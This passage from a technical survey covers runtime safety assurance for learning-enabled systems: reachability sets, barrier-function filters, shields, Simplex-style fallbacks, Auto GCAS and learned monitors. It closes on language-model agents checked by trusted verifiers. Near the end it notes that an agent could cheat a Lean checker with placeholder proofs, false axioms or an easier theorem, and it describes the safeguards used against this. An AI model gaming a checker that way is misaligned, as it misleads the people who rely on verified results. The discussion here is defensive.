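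3. Mark the states for which no command does.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear.

The unmarked states are those from which at least one controller could keep the system safe indefinitely. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls these states the "maximal safe set". The commands that avoid the marked states also serve as a fallback controller. In practice, instead of marking states, the method gives each one a number, which is the smallest margin from failure that the system would have under the best possible control.

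The cost grows very quickly with the number of variables that describe the state. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) puts it in proportion to

T · N² · Mⁿ / δ,

where n is the number of continuous variables, M the number of grid points for each, N the number of operating modes, T the time horizon and δ the time step. With 100 points per variable, the braking car's distance and speed require a grid of 10,000 points, and a system with six variables requires a trillion. In 2015, *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) described problems with about five variables as intractable. The 2026 work on robot navigation still gives a practical limit of five or six.

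The 2015 paper reduces the computation by splitting a system into parts that don't affect one another. If a drone's motions along its three axes were independent, engineers could solve three problems of 10,000 points each instead of one with a trillion. A real drone tilts to move sideways, which also reduces its lift, so this split is possible only for a simplified model.

The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) makes clear that the guarantee also depends on the bounds engineers put on disturbances. The car's formula assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 4, the car needs 56 metres instead of 31 to stop from 20 metres per second, so the set computed for a dry road contains many states from which the fallback can't prevent a collision.

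### Control barrier functions

The switching rule leaves the learned controller alone until the last moment and then overrules it completely. A control barrier function lets engineers correct commands gradually. It is a function b of the state x that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u under the command u, the command must satisfy

∇b(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α b(x).

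The left side is the rate at which b changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The inequality allows b to fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. At zero b can't fall at all, so the system stays in the safe set. At each step, a filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies the inequality. If the proposed command already satisfies it, the filter leaves the command unchanged. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) establishes this for systems with several barrier functions.

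For the braking car, let u be the acceleration and ignore the 0.2-second delay. A suitable function is b = d − 2 − v²/16, where d is the distance to the obstacle. Its rate of change is −v − vu/8, so the inequality becomes

u ≤ 8αb/v − 8.

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | b | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
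| 67 m | 40 m | 8 m/s², more than the car can produce |
| 47 m | 20 m | 0, so the car may hold its speed |
| 37 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² |
| 27 m | 0 | −8 m/s², full braking |

If the learned controller already brakes at 5 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 37 metres away, the filter changes nothing. With α = 2, the car could still hold its speed at 37 metres but would have to brake harder later.

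Finding a valid b is the difficult part, because every safe state must have at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Here, full braking always satisfies it. The simpler choice b = d − 2 would fail, because its rate of change is −v and the car can't change its speed instantly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

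### Shields from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order of events, such as "after the light turns red, don't enter the crossing until it is green". Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A program can then construct a shield from the rule and a model of the system with finitely many states. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a shield as a monitor that is correct by construction and overrides unsafe actions.

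The program first builds an automaton that tracks whether the rule still holds, and combines it with the model. It then deletes every state in which the rule is broken, and repeatedly deletes any state where every action could lead to a deleted one. During operation, the shield permits only actions that lead to the remaining states.

In a small example, the road is divided into cells and the car's speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step, the car can change its speed by at most 1 and then moves at the new speed. The rule is "always avoid the obstacle's cell". If the car has speed 2 and no free cells ahead, it can slow only to 1 and will hit the obstacle, so the program deletes that state. If the car has speed 1 and two free cells ahead, accelerating would use up both cells and lead to the deleted state. The shield therefore forbids accelerating, even though the collision would not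 happen until the next step.

A model with finitely many states is usually coarser than the machine it represents, so a shield for a real car needs a proof that the model's cells and speeds cover everything the car can do. The translations between a robot's control layers need a similar proof.

### Several protected modules on one drone

A large system may contain many unverified components. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that gives each unverified component its own fallback and decision module. The framework also lets control return from the fallback to the unverified component, which the original Simplex architecture didn't provide for.

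Each module has a safe set and a smaller, "safer" set. The decision module switches to the fallback if any commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ, and switches back once the system is in the safer set. The check covers 2Δ because the fallback also runs periodically and may not run until up to Δ after the switch. For the braking car with checks every 0.1 seconds, the longer look-ahead increases the switching distance at 20 metres per second from 33.8 to 36.7 metres.

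Desai and colleagues require the following of every module:

- Both controllers run at least once every Δ and write to the same outputs.
- Under the fallback, a system in the safe set stays there forever.
- From any state in the safe set, the fallback eventually brings the system into the safer set for at least Δ.
- From the safer set, no commands can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.

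The requirement to reach the safer set affects performance but not safety. If the fallback stops the car exactly 2 metres from an obstacle, the car is safe, but 0.2 seconds of acceleration would leave it needing 2.2 metres, so the learned controller doesn't get control back until the obstacle moves.

Modules that meet these requirements can be combined if they share no programs or outputs. Desai and colleagues prove that the combined system then keeps every module's safety properties. They define each module's properties to hold however its surroundings behave, and connecting it to other modules only restricts that behaviour.

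They tested the framework on a drone that patrols a simulated city, with separate modules for route planning, flight control and the battery. The battery module's fallback lands the drone. It takes over when

charge − (most charge any commands could use in 2Δ) < charge needed to land from the greatest height,

and gives back control only when the battery is more than 85% full. To test the planning module, the researchers deliberately added bugs to the route planner.

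A drone flew a course past four points in 10 seconds with the unverified flight controller, which can cause collisions, in 24 seconds with the fallback alone, and in 14 seconds with both. In 104 hours of simulated patrols covering about 1,505 kilometres, the fallbacks took control 109 times to avert a potential failure, and the unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Each time, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the fallback soon enough. The proof assumes that the fallback always runs in time, which the operating system used in the experiments doesn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but left that for later work. The simulated city was an easy environment, with a known map, fixed obstacles and no wind.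 A later version, *SOTER on ROS* (2020), makes much of the software reusable, but engineers still have to write the protection modules for each application.

### A fielded system in fighter aircraft

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the unverified controller is a human pilot. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

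The system follows the Simplex rule, with a pull-up as the fallback. It compares the aircraft's current and projected position with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, it begins an automatic recovery at the last instant at which it can still avoid the ground. One of Air Combat Command's requirements is that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

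The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of those pilots, a trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16.

These rescues are good evidence that a fallback can work in actual use. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths. That figure is harder to assess, because the laboratory helped develop the system and neither it nor the manufacturer reports the number of failures or unnecessary pull-ups alongside the rescues.

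### Filters that are themselves learned

Grids are impractical for robots with many joints. A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10¹¹⁶ points. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate how safe a state or command is, and use these estimates in the filter.

*FAITH* (2026) does this for a humanoid of that size. A laser scanner measures the surroundings 10 times per second, and the learned filter and controller together set the joints' target positions 50 times per second. When the filter finds no safe command, it looks for the one with the least predicted harm. Safety improved in simulation, but the tests on the physical robot produced no safety statistics. The filter also has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

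*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) deals with such errors by adjusting the filter while it runs. The method records how wrong earlier safety predictions were and uses this to calculate a range for the next one. If the proposed command might be unsafe given that range, the method switches to a learned safe controller. In simulations of a simple car and another robot task, it led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations. The researchers describe their guarantee as soft rather than hard.

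*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a learned filter that kept a system within its limits under both strong and weak noise, and hardly intervened when the original commands were safe. The system was a double integrator, a mass that moves along a line, which has only two state variables. The test therefore doesn't show that the method works on systems with too many state variables for grid-based methods.

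These filters may well reduce accidents, but they lack the main advantage of Simplex. If the filter is learned, safety again depends on the accuracy of a network that nobody has fully verified.

### When the decision module relies on learned perception

The decision module needs the system's state as input. In many cars the distance to the obstacle comes from a learned estimator, so an error there can give the learned controller, the decision module and the fallback a wrong distance at the same time. Simplex protects a car against a bad learned controller, but not against bad estimates that the decision module itself uses. Desai and colleagues assume trusted state estimators that are accurate within known bounds. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the full state, and acknowledge that reconstructing it from past observations is error-prone.

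If engineers have a bound on the estimator's error, they can add it to the switching distance. With an error of up to 3 metres and a check every 0.1 seconds, the fallback takes over at an estimated distance of 36.8 metres instead of 33.8. But the proof then holds only if the perception bound does, and the bound that Miao and colleagues learned from data sometimes failed.

Another option is to give the decision module its own sensor. The module needs only distance and speed, so it could use radar and wouldn't have to recognise pedestrians in images. This helps if the two sensors rarely fail together, but the car may brake for harmless metal objects.

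A fault in conventional equipment can also disable a fallback. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared on a night mission in January 2026 after its pilot said a mission computer fault kept him from determining his altitude. The aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, but in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the loss on that, because Auto GCAS uses data from the mission computer and couldn't have acted if that computer had failed.

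### When there is no safe stop

A stationary car can usually stay where it is, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback must be either a maneuver it can continue indefinitely or a way to end the flight. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs out, so engineers have to include the fuel level in the state, as Desai and colleagues did with the drone's battery. The recoverable set then shrinks during the flight, and the fallback must take over while a landing site is still within range.

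Even for a car, stopping may satisfy only part of the requirement. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane avoids the obstacle ahead, but a lorry may hit it from behind. Engineers can include following traffic in the model, but some situations will then have no safe command.

The system can also end up outside the recoverable set without any mistake by the learned controller. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, no controller can stop in time by braking. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, but the fallback is still useful because full braking reduces the impact speed from 72 to about 43 km/h. FAITH extends this reasoning to robots for which the best command is less obvious, by choosing the command with the least predicted harm.

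### What caution costs

Because the decision module allows for the worst possible commands, it often overrides a learned controller that would have behaved well. One remedy is a better fallback. With brakes that achieve a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, the switching distance at 20 metres per second falls from 33.8 to 31.0 metres, without any change to the learned controller.

A more accurate switching test also helps, but it takes more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that current methods either calculate reachable states during operation, which takes a lot of computation, or use fixed approximations of the recoverable set, which take little computation but are overcautious. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022)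 takes the second approach and only has to evaluate a polynomial at each check, even when a neural network is in control.

Barrier functions have a similar problem. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, observe that engineers often add a filter with fixed, hand-tuned constants to an already trained network, with overly conservative results. They instead train the network and the constants together, but still start from a valid barrier function.

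Training with a fallback in place can also make the network dependent on it. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum. When a network issued an unrecoverable command, some networks learned from the safe command that the fallback substituted, while others received a penalty for their own command. In tests from 1,000 random starting states, the networks that had learned from the substitutes issued an unrecoverable command in every run, while the penalised networks never did. Phan and colleagues therefore use penalties to retrain a network while the fallback is in control, so that it needs the fallback less often. The system stays safe even if the retraining goes wrong, because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

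### When protected systems endanger each other

SOTER's composition theorem requires modules to have separate outputs, but they can still affect each other physically. Suppose a car has one protected module for braking and another for steering, and its tyres can produce a total acceleration of 10 metres per second squared. Full braking at 8 leaves only √(10² − 8²) = 6 for steering. If the steering fallback needs 7 to keep the car in its lane on a bend, the car may leave the road when both fallbacks act at once. The theorem remains correct, because the steering module doesn't meet its requirements under arbitrary braking. But engineers who analysed steering only at constant speed would miss the conflict.

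Desai and colleagues recognise that when one module switches to its fallback, another may have to switch too, but they leave this coordination to future work. Fighter aircraft present a similar problem, because an aircraft near the ground may have to pull up while another is directly above it. Weber reports that the developers have combined ground and air collision avoidance in a single system, Auto ICAS, which can take both dangers into account.

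Separate vehicles are harder to coordinate. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the engineers of the rear car assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car brakes at that rate after its 0.2-second delay, it needs a gap of 6 metres to stop 2 metres behind the front car (ignoring the time between checks). If the front car is then fitted with better brakes and makes an emergency stop at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car hits it at a relative speed of about 19 km/h, even though both fallbacks worked as designed.

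*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a scheme in which each vehicle has its own fallback and decision module. The scheme can keep participating vehicles a safe distance apart, but on a public road the car in front may have a different manufacturer and no decision module. The rear car's engineers can allow for this by assuming that the car in front might stop instantly. Their car then has to keep a gap of about 34 metres at 20 metres per second, and other drivers will often pull into that gap.

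## Checking design assumptions while the system runs

A fallback protects the car only while the engineers' other assumptions hold, for example that the road is dry, the brakes work and the distance estimate stays within its error bound. Engineers can't make these assumptions true in advance, but the car can check some of them as it drives. For each guarantee that depends on the learned part, the engineers therefore have to supply a list of assumptions, a signal for checking each one, and an action for the car to take when a check fails. For the braking system, the list might look like this:

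| Assumption | Signal | Action when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 20 m/s | Wheel-speed sensors | Cut the throttle |
| Dry road | Rain sensor, outside temperature | Limit the speed to 14.4 m/s |
| Braking at 8 m/s² within 0.2 s | Accelerometer, only while the car brakes | Limit the speed, request a repair |
| Daylight | Light sensor | Tell the driver that automatic braking is off |
| Clean lens | Sharpness of recent images | Wash the lens, warn the driver |
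| Estimate within 3 m of the true distance | None that measures it directly | Depends on indirect checks |

The speed check is reliable because the sensor measures the quantity in the assumption. The rain check is less reliable because a rain sensor detects drops on the windscreen, but the calculation depends on tyre grip, which can stay low on a wet road after the rain stops.

The car can't check the last assumption directly, but it can check successive estimates against the distance it has travelled, which the wheel sensors measure. If the obstacle is stationary and every estimate is within 3 metres of the truth, the decrease from one estimate to the next differs from the distance travelled by at most 6 metres. For a stationary obstacle, a larger difference proves that at least one estimate was off by more than 3 metres. But an estimator that always reports 10 metres too much passes this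 check.

### Assumptions that sensors can check

Nobody can list every situation on the road, so Seshia and colleagues propose deriving the assumptions from the system itself, an approach they call introspective environment modelling. *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS* (Seshia, 2017) describes three steps: identify the interface between the system and its surroundings, derive the weakest assumptions at that interface that guarantee safety, and monitor those assumptions during operation.

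For the braking car, let e be the overestimate of the distance, v the speed and a the deceleration that the road allows. Of the 34-metre threshold, 32 metres remain after the final gap of 2 metres, so the weakest assumption is

e + 0.2v + v²/(2a) ≤ 32.

The car can't evaluate this inequality, because it never knows e and can measure a only while braking. The engineers therefore replace it with separate limits: e at most 3, a at least 8 and v at most 20, which together give exactly 32 metres. These limits are stricter than necessary. A car at 20.5 metres per second with an overestimate of 1 metre needs only 31.4 metres but fails the speed check. Seshia and colleagues accept this kind of loss because the assumptions must be efficient to monitor and understandable to people.

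Engineers can recover some of the loss by adding cases. If a wet road allows a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the same inequality permits speeds up to 14.4 metres per second (52 km/h), so the car can keep driving in rain at a lower speed.

Most systems have no such formula, but engineers can search for assumptions by simulation. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) describes an algorithm that samples input histories at random and labels each good or bad by whether the system's output meets the requirement. It then proposes a temporal logic formula to describe the good histories, and revises the formula when it finds a counterexample. The formula can be too narrow. If all the good samples had speeds between 9 and 11 metres per second, "the speed is between 9 and 11" would fit them, but a car would rarely stay in that range.

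In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Briand and Isasi Parache (2021) treat this as a trade-off between soundness (admitting no unsafe inputs) and informativeness (admitting as many safe ones as possible). Their method can produce formulas that combine several variables, as the braking inequality does. They report that, on an industrial model, its assumptions were close enough to the ones engineers had written by hand to be useful.

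### What different monitors detect

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by whether they examine the stated operating conditions, the input, or the network's internal values and output. They built one of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

The monitor of operating conditions checks whether the six numbers describing the aircraft's position and attitude lie within fixed ranges. The stated conditions also include clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the monitor doesn't check these because the image collection has no record of weather or light. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images lay within the ranges, and the researchers discarded the rest.

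The detector of unfamiliar inputs measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges in each image. It rejects an image if any of these four measurements is extreme compared with the training images. If each test rejected a different 1% of ordinary images, the four together would reject 4%. Dario and colleagues warn that unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

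The last monitor checks more directly for signs of error. Before use, it records the values in the network's final layer for correct detections, groups them, and draws a box around each group. It then rejects any detection whose values fall outside every box. The researchers tested this monitor and the detector of unfamiliar inputs by adding blur, fog, noise and other damage to 2,212 test images. They left the recorded positions unchanged, so the monitor of operating conditions could not detect the damage.

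A monitor can be evaluated by the wrong answers it rejects (safety gain), the wrong answers it accepts (residual hazard) and the right answers it rejects (availability cost). Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. The monitor removes 80% of the errors, but about 70% of its alarms are false.

A car can also check local robustness for the current image while it drives. For a classifier, let the gap be the difference between its two highest scores, and suppose this gap has Lipschitz constant L. If the gap exceeds L · ε, no change of up to ε in the pixel values can alter the label. With L = 20 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.2, so a gap of 0.35 passes and a gap of 0.1 fails. Pasareanu suggests such checks against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to cause an error.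 The check doesn't test whether the label is correct, so a network that mislabels a white lorry with a large gap can still pass.

Comparing two sensors can bound an unknown error. Suppose the radar is always within 1 metre of the true distance. If the camera's estimate differs from the radar's by at most 2 metres, it is within 3 metres of the truth, as the braking calculation requires. The monitor will sometimes reject estimates that meet this requirement, because a camera error of 3 metres and a radar error of 1 metre in the opposite direction put the two estimates 4 metres apart. If the engineers allow a difference of 4 metres to avoid these false alarms, they can guarantee only a 5-metre bound and have to raise the braking threshold to 36 metres. Both guarantees hold only if the radar stays within 1 metre of the true distance.

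*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies this idea to two different learned perception models. One monitor converts the models' object lists to a common coordinate frame and flags inconsistencies. A second monitor looks for unfamiliar scenes in the camera image, and engineers use the recorded scenes to retrain the perception model. In the demonstration, a behaviour that was unfamiliar in the first round counted as known in the second. This is evidence that the mechanism works, but a few staged scenes can't show how often it would miss a hazard in traffic.

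### The TaxiNet guards

Pasareanu checks the internal activity of TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft's perception network, with rules that a program learns from training images. Each rule has the form "if this neuron is zero and that one is positive, the estimate is probably wrong". Checking a rule takes little time because the network already computes those values.

The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%, so the system can't abort at every rejection. It aborts after M rejections, for instance by handing control to the pilot. If it aborted after three consecutive rejections (M = 3) and rejections were independent, it would abort after about 213 images on average.

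Păsăreanu and colleagues also use their weakest assumption as a monitor, since they can't prove that TaxiNet satisfies it. The monitor follows the sequence of estimates and stops the aircraft when an estimate would break the assumption. In the earlier example, the aircraft has wrongly turned right and only a left turn is safe. If TaxiNet now outputs "centre, straight", the monitor stops the aircraft before the controller acts on the estimate. A shield would intervene one stage later, after the controller has chosen a command.

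With this monitor, the modelled aircraft stays safe whatever TaxiNet outputs, provided that stopping is safe and the model of the aircraft's motion is right. However, the aircraft will stop often, which makes the monitor less useful. Pasareanu therefore also calculated how often a more accurate and a less accurate network would break the assumption.

### Combining confidence from several monitors

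Many monitors give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such outputs into one estimate of the chance that a design-time proof still applies:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down the logical formula of assumptions that ensures safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded data, so that an assumption holds about 90% of the time when its monitor reports 90%.
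3. Combine the outputs according to the formula.

If safety requires both of two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine the confidences is to multiply them. With 90% confidence in a dry road and 90% in good brakes, this gives 81%. Multiplying treats the assumptions as independent. If one cause, such as an ice storm, always broke both together, the true figure would be 90%, so the product would be too low, which is the safer error. If safety requires only one of two sensors to work and the sensors tend to fail together, assuming independence gives a figure that is too high, as with the camera and laser models.

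Ruchkin and colleagues also prove how far the product can be wrong. If the monitors' calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, and certain independence conditions hold, a combined confidence of x means that both assumptions hold with probability at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂).

With x = 0.9 and errors of 0.05, that is only about 72%.

They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In one, an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and the hill is sometimes steeper than the verified model assumes. In the other, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins may get stuck. One monitor checks whether the system's state lies in the verified region, and the other checks whether recent observations fit the model. The ranking score below is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case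 more confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and how often the outcome is safe.

| | Car, ranking | Car, calibration error | Underwater, ranking | Underwater, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Model monitor | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product of both | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
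| Bayesian combination | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

The product ranked cases better than either monitor alone in both studies. The Bayesian combination did much better on the underwater vehicle, but it needs recordings of both monitors together, so separate teams can't develop the monitors independently.

The product overstated the chance of safety by up to about 18 percentage points in both studies. A more conservative calibration removed this error for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, because the model monitor's outputs became more conservative on average while its most confident outputs became less conservative. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

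### False alarms and delay

A monitor that checks the road 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour. If the car braked fully at each one, it would be unusable. To average one false alarm in 100 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be 1 in 3.6 million.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, tested a learned monitor on Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system, in simulated highway and urban traffic. The monitor predicts collisions from messages sent by the perception, prediction, planning and control modules. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, it detected more of the moments before a collision than the best competing monitor, by 37.8 percentage points in highway traffic and 29.8 in urban traffic. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on highways and 2.8 seconds before it in urban traffic. At 20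 metres per second, a car travels 56 metres in 2.8 seconds, almost twice the distance it needs to brake to a stop, but half the urban warnings left less time than that. At 10 checks a second, a 5% false-alarm rate also means 1,800 false alarms an hour, too many for the monitor to trigger emergency braking directly.

The usual remedy is a persistence rule, under which the car acts only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, three in a row occur about once in a million checks, or once every 28 hours. But false alarms tend to persist, as the estimator's errors do. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 360 false alarms an hour come in about 36 episodes, 29 of which last at least three checks. The car would have to wait for 35 alarms in a row to get down to about one false intervention an hour.

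Waiting also delays the response to real failures, and engineers have to include that delay in the braking calculation. Suppose the estimator breaks its 3-metre bound just after a check, and the monitor raises an alarm at every check from then on. The third alarm comes almost 0.3 seconds after the failure, and in 0.3 seconds a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 6 metres. The controller's threshold therefore has to rise from 34 to 40 metres, which is the highest value compatible with the contract that forbids full braking while the reported distance exceeds 40 metres. With a rule of 35 alarms, the delay is 3.5 seconds, the car covers 70 metres, and the threshold would have to be 104 metres.

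Even these figures assume that the monitor never misses a real failure. If each check instead has an independent 80% chance of detecting the failure, getting three alarms in a row takes 4.8 checks on average, and no fixed number of checks guarantees them. The engineers can then give only a probability that the car will react in time.

### Components that keep learning

All these checks apply to a component whose behaviour was fixed before deployment. If a component keeps learning, its contract must hold after every update, and its monitors may also need updating. For example, a monitor that compares a network's internal values with recorded boxes can become useless when further training changes those values.

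In *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, Bychkov (2026) studies a swarm in which three kinds of learning run at once. In the worked example, each drone adjusts its own network every 20 milliseconds, the swarm's coordination policy changes every 2 seconds, and a third process revises the learning rules every 20 seconds. Each change alters the conditions in which the other processes learn.

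To keep the slowest process from breaking the contracts of the others, Bychkov defines a contract's robustness margin as the distance from the current parameters θ to the nearest ones that violate it. An update is allowed only if

size of the update < smallest margin of any contract.

Such an update can't violate a contract, and it reduces each margin by at most the size of the update. Suppose a braking controller keeps adjusting its threshold, which must stay at 34 metres or more. At 35 metres the margin is 1 metre. The controller may lower the threshold by 0.4 metres twice, which leaves a margin of 0.2 metres. A third step of that size is forbidden because it is larger than the remaining margin. The car can also monitor the margin and raise an alarm when it becomes small, before any contract fails.

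The margin is easy to calculate for a single threshold. To calculate it for a neural network, engineers would need to know which of the network's possible parameter settings violate the contract, and for the distance estimator they can't determine this for even one setting. Bychkov suggests approximating the margin numerically when the contract is complicated, but an approximate margin doesn't support the proof.

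The swarm's figures, which come from assumed parameters rather than an experiment, illustrate how much a limit on each update can help. With the limit, the information the drones pass to the coordination policy shifts by at most 0.05 between policy updates, compared with 1.05 without it. The bounds on performance are loose, allowing a loss of up to 47% of the best achievable result for 10 drones and 13% for 100. Bychkov guarantees the drones' safety responses more simply, by freezing the parts of their networks that produce those responses.

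### Monitors that are themselves learned

Nobody can bound a learned monitor's errors for every situation either, so engineers might want a second monitor to check the first, and a third to check the second. Ruchkin and colleagues name monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a long-term goal. An extra monitor helps only if it fails in different situations from the component it checks. If an estimator and its monitor both learned from recordings without low sun, they may fail together when the sun is low.

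Cheng and colleagues search for the monitor's mistakes and train it on them. In each round, their program simulates new scenarios similar to those the monitor got wrong, avoids regions it has already sampled heavily, and retrains the monitor. On dangerous situations the monitor had previously missed, this improved the F1 score, which penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, by up to 13.2 points more than random sampling or a search for collisions did. The search covers only what the simulator can vary, such as the vehicles' starting positions and speeds.

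Another partial answer is to end the chain of monitors with a check that isn't learned. Dario and colleagues note that most monitors of operating conditions consist of explicit rules, which engineers can verify and certify. A speed limit, for example, needs no monitor beyond a test of the speed sensor. But rules cover only the conditions that someone listed. For other conditions, engineers can measure a learned monitor's miss rate or set its alarm threshold by conformal prediction. The result applies to situations like those they tested.

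Engineers can also restrict what a learned monitor may do. If it can make the car brake earlier but never later, a missed alarm leaves the car no less safe than it would be without the monitor. The safety proof then doesn't depend on the monitor, but the engineers also can't use it to justify a higher speed or a less accurate estimator.

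## Systems built around language models

A language model is a neural network that reads text and writes text in reply. Engineers use language models to write programs and also let the models call tools, such as a function that sends an email or queries a database. A model that works through a task by calling tools is an agent.

A contract for a language model is even harder to write than one for the distance estimator. The estimator outputs a distance in metres, which engineers can compare with the true one. A language model accepts any text and may answer with any text, so neither the assumption nor the guarantee starts from a fixed range of values. Engineers can still obtain firm guarantees from the hand-engineered software around the model, such as a program that checks the model's output or one that limits what the model can do.

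### An untrusted generator with a trusted checker

In Sha's sorting example, a small verified program checked the output of a fast, unverified one. Proofs suit this arrangement well because finding one can take ingenuity, but checking that each step follows from the earlier ones is mechanical. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel is correct and accepts a proof, the theorem is true, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. A bad language model can waste time, and an update to the model may reduce the number of proofs it finds, but neither can make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

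Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for their braking study by hand, which took "significant time". For the drone study, which they consider similarly complex, the coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Their tool generates the theorem statements directly from the contracts, so the agent can't replace a hard theorem with an easier one. The comparison is informal, since they don't report the hours spent and may have learned from the first study.

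The same approach works for programs, because a program's specification is a contract. In Dafny and Verus, two systems for verified programming, the programmer writes the assumption after the word "requires" and the guarantee after "ensures". The verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract, but it often needs help, such as an invariant for each loop. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), the effort of writing proofs by hand is the main reason verified software remains rare.

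Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a program that reverses the digits of a number. It keeps a pair of numbers, the digits still to process and the result so far. For 123, the pairs are

(123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32), (0, 321).

The specification defines the right answer by a rule that moves the last digit of the first number to the end of the second until the first is 0. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, found the invariant that neither number is negative and that applying the rule to the current pair gives the final answer. This is true at the start, each pass through the loop preserves it, and when the first number reaches 0, the second is the answer. The model wrote the whole proof in about two minutes.

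A checker also has to rule out cheating. Lean lets an author leave a placeholder for a missing proof or add a new axiom, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore let the agent change only the proof, required the theorem to stay identical to the byte, and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) adds a fresh reviewer that examines each proof after Lean accepts it.

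### How often models succeed

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof. The models had five attempts on most tasks and succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Each language had a different set of tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank the languages.

*VeriContest* (2026) measured each step separately on problems from programming competitions. The best model wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, a correct specification for 57.2% and an acceptable Verus proof for 13.8%. It produced all three for only 6.8%.

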